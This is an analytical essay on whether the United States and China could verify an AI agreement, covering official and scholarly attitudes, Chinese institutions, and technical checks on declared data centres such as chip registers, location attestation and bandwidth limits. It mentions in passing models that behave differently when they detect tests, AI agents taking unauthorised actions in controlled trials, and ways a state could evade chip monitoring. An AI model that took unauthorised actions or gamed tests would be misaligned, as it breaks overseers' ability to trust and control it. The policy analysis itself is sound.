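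Dodge and Hochberg write that computing hours, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". A little later they call for strict controls on everything that goes into AI, including cloud access and "the chips already in the wild". (Both passages come from a section that, according to the paper's own note, the AI model Claude largely wrote from a conversation with one of the authors, and that the authors edited.)

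The two claims are compatible up to a point. The United States can refuse to sell chips whether or not China agrees, but inspectors would need China's permission to enter. Export controls can also be worth having even if they leak, because if smugglers get China a fifth of the chips it wants, it still goes without the rest. A treaty that China evades could be worse than none, because the United States would hold back while China used its hidden chips to move ahead.

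Denying a country chips caps its computing hours, so such caps must be possible. A ban on new sales doesn't affect chips already sold. Controlling those chips requires finding out where they are and who is using them, and controlling cloud access requires checking who is renting the machines. An agreement could use the same information. Dodge and Hochberg can reasonably doubt that China would provide it honestly, but they can't rely on it for export controls and also hold that nobody can get it.

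The paper's evidence of leaks counts against both a treaty and American export controls. Singapore charged three men over an alleged scheme to deceive Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review cited in the paper found that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted chips through cloud services. Such chips would be as hard for treaty inspectors to find as they are for American export officials.

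### Impossible, or not ready?

Dodge and Hochberg make two different claims. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, and in the next sentence they call the visibility it needs "impossible" with AI.

Some promises may be impossible to verify even in principle, because an inspector would observe the same things whether or not the other side was cheating. If a government pledged to delete a model, for instance, no search could prove that nobody had kept a copy on a hard drive. In other cases verification is possible in principle but not ready, because cheating would make a difference that nobody can yet detect reliably and securely. Telling training from ordinary use on a known group of chips looks more like this second case, and companies such as Amodo are working on it.

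Koonin titles his section on the problem "No IAEA for AI", after the international nuclear inspectorate, but he doesn't treat the difficulty as permanent. He expects research into how AI models work internally to make oversight easier. He also supports narrow agreements that are more practical to check, such as limits on AI that designs biological weapons.

Treaty supporters concede some of these points. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal, the speaker acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work and that some verification methods may not be feasible.

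Governments can also disagree about how much verification is enough. In early 1963, both Moscow and Washington saw some point in on-site inspections under a complete nuclear test ban, but they differed over the number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while Washington wanted seven.

If verification is not ready, the sensible response is to delay the most demanding agreements and develop the tools. Hawks raise the serious objection that AI may advance faster than inspection, so verification could remain unready for as long as it matters. Chinese intentions would then be decisive in practice, even if the technical problem were solvable.

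### How much the relationship can bear

McGuire is more hopeful than Dodge and Hochberg, but no more trusting. He thinks China and the United States share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists and will eventually have to cooperate. For now, he thinks Beijing is more worried about falling further behind, and he cites the 2024 Geneva talks as evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes those talks as achieving little, and it rejects any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments.

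McGuire thinks a serious agreement is out of reach as long as China believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, so he thinks September's modest results may be near the limit. He still sees some use in talks, which could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence, VOA reported.

He sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could loosen chip controls and hope China responds in good faith, wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change Chinese priorities, or tighten the controls until China is much further behind. He prefers the last, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on their own. They would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models would help Washington detect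 violations.

So even McGuire, who says that any agreement today would be "impossible to verify", relies on detection, but he doesn't explain how better models would find a hidden project. His plan also assumes that a bigger gap would make Beijing more willing to settle, which others doubt. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib would use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) thinks a narrowing gap gives both governments reason to agree on red lines, since neither can risk letting the other turn advanced AI into a weapon without such limits.

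McGuire's plan also depends on American intentions, because widening the lead to two years would take a US government willing to refuse sales of AI chips to China. On 19 November 2026 Reuters reported a House committee's finding that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a headline on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works.

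## How readings of Chinese concern shape verdicts on agreements

People who argue about an AI agreement with China usually disagree about both whether Chinese leaders really fear losing control of AI and whether inspectors could catch them cheating. Someone could believe that Xi is afraid but that nobody could check his promises, or that he is bluffing but inspectors could hold him to his promises anyway. But most people in the debate are either hopeful about both questions or doubtful about both.

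### Real fear, or useful language

On one reading, Chinese leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote that the danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". The research group Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, The Korea Times reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an April trip to Shanghai and Beijing on which American visitors found that their hosts shared their concern about loss of control. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party has a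 self-interested reason for concern, because it wants above all to stay in power and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule.

On the other reading, China's talk of human control serves strategic ends. It could make Beijing look responsible while it tries to shape international rules, and it might encourage Americans to hold back. The Republican congresswoman Kat Cammack wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. When American officials raised runaway AI in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed the subject as academic and turned to export controls, according to four attendees quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Seth Center, who led the State Department's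 delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese sought geopolitical advantage. China has also rejected calls to slow development, and Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

Both readings may be wrong. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese leaders don't see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Their companies have so little computing power that AI improving itself beyond human control seems a long way off. He thinks Beijing worries more that AI could help start a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. That fear could be sincere, but a treaty on runaway AI wouldn't address it.

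The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably worries most about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model, and believes it has Chinese companies under control. Leaders with that fear would welcome limits on American laboratories but see less need for limits on Chinese ones.

Chinese experts may also be more worried than the officials who set policy. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China he had the impression that some people in Washington hadn't known Chinese elites were discussing AI safety. When his interviewer asked whether the Chinese AI leaders who care about safety have any say in policy, Mallaby agreed that the question was fair. The interviewer had asked the same about American AI leaders.

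### Four positions

Combining the two readings with two views of verification gives four positions:

| Chinese concern | Verification | Closest holder | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fear | Strong enough | Wagman | Agree on warning signs, and slow development when they appear |
| Real fear | Too weak | Center for American Progress | Start talks on slowing down, with steps that need little checking |
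| Serves other ends | Strong enough | Scher and colleagues | Halt progress towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to enforce the halt |
| Serves other ends | Too weak | Dodge and Hochberg | Refuse a treaty, deny China the technology and go faster |

Some of these people fit their row only loosely. Scher and colleagues are in the third row because they designed their treaty for governments that don't trust each other and think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they don't accuse Beijing of faking its concern. Their treaty would still need a coalition worried enough to start it.

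People can share both of Dodge and Hochberg's doubts and still want a different policy. The R Street Institute would keep talking to China and even accept voluntary norms, but not a binding agreement. It points to the Cold War hotline, which kept enemies in contact during crises without limiting their weapons.

Wagman's two beliefs both favour an agreement, and Dodge and Hochberg's both count against one, so it is hard to tell from their conclusions how much their views of China matter. People with one belief that favours an agreement and one that counts against it are more informative.

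### If China is afraid but nobody can check

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published its report shortly before the September talks. It argues that the two governments needn't trust each other to discuss slowing the most advanced development, provided both understand how bad losing control could be. It mentions critics who say that nobody could monitor or enforce Beijing's promises, but it doesn't propose a way to do so. The five steps it recommends mostly avoid the problem:

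1. Set up an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns.
2. Define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI, as distinct from commercial competition.
3. Create a working group on slowing development, and announce when it will next meet.
4. Declare jointly that both countries should publish their research on alignment and on keeping control of AI.
5. Have both presidents say publicly that they are worried about losing control.

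If China broke most of these promises, the United States wouldn't lose much by having kept them. The report concludes that even if only the Americans published their research, they might still benefit, because Chinese developers could use the findings to make their own models safer.

The fourth step may be less harmless than it looks, because a technique that makes a model reliably follow instructions could also make it a better product or weapon. None of the five steps slows AI development. They prepare for a later agreement that would, but that agreement would need verification, which the report does not explain.

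The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for sharing AI tests and safeguards, and thinks the next safety breakthrough could just as easily come from China. It also notes that over the past four years China has introduced the world's most detailed AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation. That shows Beijing is willing to regulate its companies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown.

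The author Robert Wright doubts that narrow agreements will be enough. Some American analysts who worry about AI but distrust China argue that the two countries could make such agreements while staying hostile, as Washington and Moscow did. Wright calls this "surgical collaboration" in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. He thinks that as AI advances, security will require ever more detailed coordination between the two governments, supported by deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. Those ties would create what he calls "organic transparency", which would supplement the formal transparency that agreements provide.

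A Chinese laboratory that exchanged researchers with American universities and sold to American customers would be harder to keep secret. Wright's idea could therefore help inspectors as well as diplomats. It would probably help inspectors least with secret military projects, the ones they most need to find, because a government running one wouldn't invite visiting scholars. Close scientific ties also make espionage easier, which is largely why hawks want fewer ties.

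Like the strategist Colin Gray, Wright doubts that a treaty can do much for two governments that remain enemies. Gray thought arms control had to wait for better relations, so he expected little from it. Wright, however, sees this doubt as a reason to improve the relationship.

Other assessments before the September summit were more modest. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Wright would welcome such a deal but think it inadequate. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) added in its headline that readers shouldn't count them out either. The think tank's weekly column, *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), called for putting the threat from advanced AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

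### If China is not to be trusted but somebody might check

Jeremie and Edouard Harris distrust Beijing but expect Washington to make a deal with it. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which in 2024 published an assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. On an earlier podcast, Faggella's *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, they argued that trusting China on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) was dangerous. They cited spying in Western laboratories and said slowing China's progress might be vital. They also discussed tamper-proof chips as a way to verify an agreement.

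By July 2026 Jeremie Harris was saying that a treaty with China was "going to have to be on the table". Wright explains Harris's reasoning in NonZero. The Trump administration had just kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed their risks. If Washington did this regularly, American companies would lose time, and Chinese companies could use that time to race ahead. Harris saw two ways to prevent this. One was a treaty that the United States could verify and enforce, although he called verification "very hard". The other was to disrupt China's ability to build AI through "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war.

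Harris wanted a treaty because he distrusted China. If he had expected Beijing to hold back whenever Washington did, there would have been less need for one.

The brothers later told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter", because Senate ratification would require two-thirds of the senators voting. They had also interviewed leading arms control negotiators for their post *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, which concludes that no treaty will happen if things continue as they are.

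The Harris brothers do expect an emergency deal after a disaster. Jeremie Harris imagined an AI incident that left 93 million people without power for a month and killed two million. Trump would then meet Xi, and the Americans would need to make sure China had stopped its dangerous development. But "today we do not have the verification technology" to do that confidently, he said. The brothers want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement before such a disaster.

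The Senate could block a treaty even if Xi were sincere, and missing technology would be a problem with any partner. Chinese fear still matters to the plan, but the disaster is supposed to create it. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly thought that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

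Relying on a disaster is risky, even apart from the deaths. Each government might blame the other for it, or the fear might fade before officials had worked out the details. A crisis also wouldn't produce inspection equipment that takes years to develop. If Trump and Xi agreed over a weekend to stop before that equipment was ready, each would have to rely on the other's intentions in the meantime.

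Chris McGuire, the former US official, also thinks Chinese fear alone wouldn't produce a deal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that both governments regard reducing AI risk as crucial but less important than leading in AI. If so, Chinese leaders could believe every warning about loss of control and still refuse to slow down because they thought they could win.

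McGuire supports this with the history of arms control. He says that every past agreement between two countries on strategic arms either involved countries at overall parity or came after one had decided it couldn't win. His main example of the second kind is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had concluded that his country couldn't afford to continue the arms race. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

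It was also the first major arms treaty to rely on binding, intrusive inspection. Earlier treaties had depended almost entirely on national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence that each side used without the other's permission. According to McGuire, the Soviets signed because they had come to want a deal, an explanation that doesn't depend on the Americans having trusted them first.

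There have been few such treaties, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also concerns weapons that both sides considered central to their power. A narrow agreement to keep AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists wouldn't require China to give up the race, so China might accept one even if it didn't think it had lost.

### The same warning, different verdicts

Even if the two governments signed an agreement, their officials would have to interpret what inspectors found. For example, a Chinese data centre might use far more power than expected for three weeks, and its operator might blame a faulty cooling system.

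Suppose that a warning sign like this appears in 80% of cases of cheating and 10% of cases of compliance. One observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that China is cheating. In 1,000 such cases, China would be cheating in 50, and the sign would appear in 40 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 cases where China was complying. So if the observer sees the sign, the chance of cheating is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

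Another observer starts with a 50% estimate of cheating. In 1,000 cases, the sign would appear in 400 cases of cheating and 50 of compliance, so the estimate rises to about 89%.

Both have reasoned correctly by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. But if each wants to leave the agreement when cheating looks more likely than not, the first will stay and the second will leave. So although inspection was meant to make beliefs about China's intentions unnecessary, the decision still depends on them when the evidence is ambiguous.

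A clean report wouldn't make the two observers agree either. If the sign didn't appear, the first observer's estimate would fall to about 1%, but the second's would still be about 18%.

Better inspection would reduce the disagreement. If the sign appeared in 95% of cases of cheating but only 1% of cases of compliance, the first observer, on seeing it, would put the chance of cheating at about 83% and the second at 99%, and both would want to leave. An honest China would also face fewer false alarms. At the original 10% rate, seven independent checks would probably produce at least one false alarm.

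### Is the argument really about verification?

Some of the people who, like David Sacks, reject verification probably do so because they distrust China, and some cooperation advocates probably accept it because they want a deal.

But distrust can be a good reason to demand stricter verification, since the detection threshold is higher for a government that doesn't fear AI. A government determined to cheat would also try harder to hide it, which could lower the chance of catching it. It is harder to justify letting a view of China affect purely technical estimates, such as how much electricity 10,000 chips use.

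The two kinds of judgement are hard to separate in practice. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes a Cold War dispute over whether a country could hide an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. The cavity would muffle the shock waves that seismologists listened for. The method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave.

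Opponents of a complete test ban chose the assumptions that made tests easiest to hide, and said any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how difficult cheating would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but they couldn't decide how much risk to accept on scientific grounds alone. Daley expects the same dispute over limits on AI training.

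Someone's view of China doesn't have to determine their verdict on agreements. The Harrises distrust Beijing but want Washington to be ready to enforce a deal with it. Wright wants far closer ties with China but doubts that formal agreements would provide enough transparency.

These examples can't show how often people's views of China decide their verdicts on agreements, because they come from a few prominent people, mostly American. Many of them were arguing for a policy, and may have reached their conclusion first and then chosen the arguments about verification that supported it. Few of them say how likely inspectors would be to catch a violation, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about that likelihood or about how much cheating to tolerate.

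An experiment could help separate experts' technical judgement of an inspection system from their view of China. Researchers could describe the same system and the same hidden data centre to two groups of experts, telling one group that the site was in China and the other that it was in Britain. They would then ask how likely the system was to find the data centre, and what chance of detection would be high enough to sign an agreement. Experts could reasonably demand a higher chance for China. But if they also thought that identical sensors would work less well on identical chips there, their view of China would be affecting their technical judgement.

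## Chinese views of verification and of American sincerity

Researchers could run the same experiment in Shanghai, telling half of the experts that the hidden data centre was in Nevada. Some Chinese analysts distrust Washington much as American hawks distrust Beijing. They wonder whether Americans who talk about AI safety are really afraid of AI or are using safety as a respectable reason to hold China back.

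Chinese scholars have explained this suspicion at greater length than Chinese officials have. Scholars may be defending government policy, trying to change it, or doing neither, so their articles don't prove what the government thinks.

### The Foreign Ministry's reply to Amodei

The Chinese government responded on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published his call for slower progress. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, told reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

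Guo was answering a narrower question than whether China would slow down. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, a reporter had asked him about American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States. He said, roughly translated from Chinese, that those companies were "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". In the reported remarks, he didn't say whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries, though his praise for open development doesn't suggest much enthusiasm for one.

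Other official statements combined concern about AI with suspicion of America. These views are compatible, since a government can believe both that the danger is real and that its rival is exploiting it. That weekend, KPBS reported, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. The head of the Ministry of State Security also wanted China to move faster in building a system to manage AI's security risks. MIRI, which wants an agreement, reports in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that Xi had called in July for constant improvements in the measures that prevent loss of control.

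Trump gave Beijing a simpler reason to doubt American sincerity. He called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If a speech by Xi is weak evidence that he fears an AI catastrophe, these remarks are at least some evidence that Trump doesn't. But his administration placed a temporary hold on two American models earlier in the year, which is evidence that he does.

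### Dong Ting on proof and promises

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains how a safety rule can turn into industrial policy. The main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company gave to selected institutions in April and opened more widely only after adding safeguards. Dong objects that Americans mostly wrote the standards by which Mythos was judged dangerous, that outsiders can't tell who assessed it, and that access to such models depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record.

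Dong thinks that the vocabulary of AI safety now also serves to shield favoured companies, control who can enter the market and give export controls "a respectable name". One example is "safety case", the term for a developer's argument that its system is safe enough to release.

Dong doesn't give figures on who received access, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes a case that fits the complaint. By June, a US order based on export-control rules had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, another Anthropic model, because adversaries might trick it into ignoring its safeguards. But a government that cared only about safety might also keep a dangerous model away from its rivals. Dong concedes that when the same words describe a real risk and justify excluding a competitor, the two purposes are hard to tell apart.

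A better test of American sincerity would be whether Washington imposed limits that hurt American companies and gave them no advantage over Chinese ones. A government that feared AI would restrict its own laboratories as well as exports, while one that only wanted to contain China would restrict only exports. Amodei recommends both, so a Chinese reader can find support in his essay for either interpretation.

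Dong accepts that advanced models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. The article opens with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. All took place during controlled tests, and none is known to have caused harm. Dong also understands why a Chinese safety pledge, "however sincere it may be", would not convince Washington if no outsider could check it.

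Dong would have the two countries cooperate first and rebuild trust afterward, the reverse of what people often suggest. Cold War negotiators did the same when they relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. Before a company released a model, third parties would run tests that others could repeat, checking whether it could write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove some of this to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data.

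Amodo, which builds verification hardware, proposes much the same check. It is encouraging that Dong, a scholar in Beijing, wants it too, although China has a stake in the details. Dong recommends that the two countries design the tests together, which would give China more influence over standards that Americans now dominate.

Dong admits that political arguments would persist over where to draw red lines and whose test data to use. Because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, Dong thinks checks must be continuous and designed on the assumption that states will try to evade them. The proposals mostly concern models that a developer presents for testing, so they would do much less to reassure either government that the other had no secret training run.

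A different commentary from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Dong works, is more optimistic about motives. It finds encouraging signs that the two countries increasingly agree that AI safety is important, and it cites the heads of leading laboratories in both. But laboratory heads don't negotiate treaties, and their agreement about safety wouldn't remove the suspicion Dong describes.

### Why the weaker side may distrust a deal

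Chinese distrust of such agreements is older than the argument over AI. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who used to work in Beijing, said in The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) that most Chinese geopolitical strategists were unfamiliar with arms control and deeply sceptical of it. They didn't believe it could stabilise relations with Washington and saw it as a tool a stronger country uses to undermine the security of a weaker one.

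To see how that might work for AI, suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 20. If both governments freeze these totals, the Americans keep their five-to-one lead. If the governments instead agree to cap each side at 50 units, the Americans must give up half their computing power, while the Chinese may more than double theirs.

The strategists Zhao describes would fear the freeze, while Dodge and Hochberg would fear the ceiling. Each side can therefore suspect the other of wanting an agreement to gain an advantage, and each may be right about some version of the deal.

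War on the Rocks found similar suspicion among Chinese observers after the Biden administration extended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. These observers welcomed the extension but expected Washington to use its calls for arms control to claim "moral supremacy" while still seeking military superiority.

Zhao was reporting these views and doesn't share all of them. In a January 2020 essay on the Carnegie Endowment's website, he argued that arms control could prevent future threats to China. He wrote that the collapse of a US–Russian missile treaty had left China with a much larger security problem, so a serious Chinese effort to help preserve the rest of US–Russian arms control would be worthwhile.

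Zhao's evidence mostly concerns nuclear weapons, and Chinese strategists may think differently about AI, where China is much closer to matching the United States than it was in nuclear warheads in 2020. Their scepticism also can't be the only obstacle. According to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026), Zhao told a briefing in March 2026 that Beijing had little incentive to join nuclear talks because Trump's aggression towards Venezuela, Iran and Greenland had reduced the international pressure on China.

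Trump had also accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test in 2020, which China denied. If Washington made a similar accusation under an AI agreement, Chinese officials would hardly accept American intelligence as proof. They would want evidence they could examine themselves, from instruments they trusted.

### Claims that both sides could check

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers consider how the two countries might produce such evidence (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on lessons from past cooperation to ask what joint verification of AI could achieve and where it would fall short. They argue that verification could give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its safety commitments, and so let the two cooperate on more cross-border risks.

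They write about *shared* commitments, so their view is closer to the weak claim that verification can replace trust than to the strong claim that it can replace concern about catastrophic risk.

Much of the work of verification is turning a governance goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. No inspector could confirm the goal that "humans should stay in control of AI." In a hypothetical example, the two governments might replace it with the claim that no data centre on an agreed list used more than half of its chips for a single training run in October, which an inspector could find to be true or false. But this claim captures only part of the goal, because a company might lose control of a model it had trained on fewer chips.

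Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches that could complement one another, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the October claim, the approaches might look like this:

- **Oversight:** inspectors visit the data centre, read its records and interview its engineers.
- **Proof:** the operator supplies cryptographic evidence that nobody has altered the records since October, without revealing what the chips were computing.
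- **Infrastructure:** devices in the chips or the network cables measure how many chips are working together.

It makes sense to combine inspections with cryptographic proofs, because an engineer can lie to an inspector, and a proof that nobody altered a record doesn't show that the record was accurate. A device that measures traffic directly could help with both problems, but somebody has to build it.

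Chinese officials would worry that an American verification device contained a backdoor, a hidden way for its maker to gain access, and American officials would worry about a Chinese one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) includes backdoors among the risks of joint technical work. Two of those researchers, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the 2026 paper, which discusses how the countries could do verification research that both would trust. If engineers from both countries could take the device apart, neither government would have to accept the other's word that it had no backdoor.

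Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and companies. By putting their names to the project, Chinese experts have done more than endorse safety in general, but their participation doesn't commit the Chinese government to giving anyone access.

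### Who in Beijing would carry out an agreement

Even if Xi decided to comply, his officials would have to find the relevant companies, understand what they were doing and make them stop. Asia Society argues that neither government is well prepared for this, because few people have both the expertise to understand advanced models and the power to give orders.

Several bodies share authority over AI in China. The jobs in the last column of this table are inferences from each body's existing responsibilities, since no agreement has assigned them.

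| Body | Existing responsibility | Possible job under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content, algorithms and data, including clearance of generative AI services | Block the public release of a model |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Set standards for monitoring equipment |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and data centre infrastructure | Report large data centres |
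| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding | Withhold money from banned research |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, enforcement and intelligence | Look for undeclared sites |
| Foreign Ministry | International negotiations | Handle American complaints |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI | Report military projects |

As of June 2026, none of them both specialised in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models and had authority across all these areas. The Foreign Ministry, which may be the most visible to Americans, lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others. The armed forces report through a separate channel, so a civilian negotiator's promise might have little effect on a military laboratory.

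China has people who can test models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025 and sometimes described as the country's AI safety institute, is a network of existing institutions. It doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do. In July 2025, one of these, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. Two months later, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

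The testers' position is weaker than this activity suggests. According to Asia Society, they don't appear to work as closely with AI companies as American testers do, or to have the security-agency connections needed to test models under classified conditions. The Carnegie Endowment says technical research on the safety of advanced AI is newer in China than in the United States.

This would be a serious problem for an agreement that required the government to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. It would matter less for a limit on the number of chips in a data centre, because planning officials could count chips and measure electricity use without knowing how to test a model for deception.

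Chinese negotiators could also have doubts about the United States. Even if they believed every American promise, they could still ask who in Washington would carry it out. The US government's main team for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with companies under voluntary arrangements and can't stop them from releasing anything. In April, the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days because he had once worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

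### Local officials and companies

Local governments also do not always carry out Beijing's orders. During a national campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. Compliance improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

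AI could create similar temptations. Local leaders gain prestige and promotion from growth, and a successful AI company or a cluster of data centres brings in investment. These officials might warn a favoured company before an inspection or help it to describe a training run as something else. Companies also have their own reasons to hide things. When China's National Data Administration tried to compile an inventory of corporate data, companies reportedly resisted because they wanted to protect a valuable asset. They might be just as reluctant to list their chips, especially any bought in violation of American export controls.

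If 20 companies each have a 5% chance of breaking an agreement in a given year without Beijing's approval, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A violation would then probably occur within a year even if the Chinese government fully intended to comply. American inspectors who found an unreported cluster of chips couldn't tell from the hardware alone whether a local official or the national leadership had hidden it.

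Foreign inspectors could therefore be useful to a Chinese government that meant to comply, since they might find what local officials had concealed from Beijing. There is some precedent for admitting them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities in China alongside Chinese regulators. But these are civilian facilities that China has offered for inspection, so the visits are little guide to whether Beijing would open a military data centre.

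## What inspectors could check in declared data centres

If Beijing and Washington each opened a large data centre to the other's inspectors, the inspectors would want to count the chips, make sure that none left the site, and confirm that the chips weren't carrying out a banned training run. If the agreement required safety tests, they would also have to confirm that the operator had tested the model it was really using.

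Inspectors could easily count the chips in a declared data centre. Telling what the chips are doing is much harder, because training a model and answering customers' questions both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. The evidence that would distinguish the two is in code and data that the operator wants to keep secret.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by the MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), examines all of these checks. It assumes that the cheating party is a government with full access to its own chips and billions of dollars to spend on evasion. It also gives rough estimates, dating from November 2024, of how long each method would take to develop.

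### Counting the chips

In the low-tech method, each government lists its AI data centres, the chips in them and the owners. Inspectors visit, read the identifiers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list. Cameras then monitor the racks, and staff at jointly run checkpoints examine what passes through the gates, because the operator could otherwise remove the chips after the visit.

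Scher and Thiergart think registers and counts could begin within a year and monitored gates within two. New chips would be the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and no central record shows where they are.

The high-tech method is to have each chip report its own location. The chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The operator could delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but nobody can make the reply travel faster than light. Using several servers in different places would narrow the area.

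This might show that a chip sold to Singapore had not gone to Beijing, but it would be less useful for showing that a chip was still in a declared building rather than a secret one across town.

The key is the weak point, because engineers who extracted it could put it in another device at the declared site. That device would answer the challenges while the real chip was used elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips could protect it from a determined state. They think designing more secure chips would take at least two years.

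Existing chips could instead go into tamper-proof boxes, each with a small secure processor that reports on the chip and a mechanism that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. Developing the boxes might take one or two years, and making and fitting them another. Until then, cameras and inspectors could do the same job, if the host government let them in.

### Ruling out a banned training run

If the agreement bans training runs above a certain size, an operator could prove compliance by switching its chips off, but few governments would accept that for long, because the same chips might be running valuable services. Inspectors could instead read all the code on the machines. That would need no new technology, but it would expose some of the country's most valuable secrets. The other methods are meant to let inspectors check compliance while seeing less.

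One of the more promising measures is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, each group processes different data, then the groups exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is about two terabytes. If inspectors restricted each group of 128 chips to an outside connection of one gigabit per second, sending that set once would take more than four hours, and a training run needs many exchanges.

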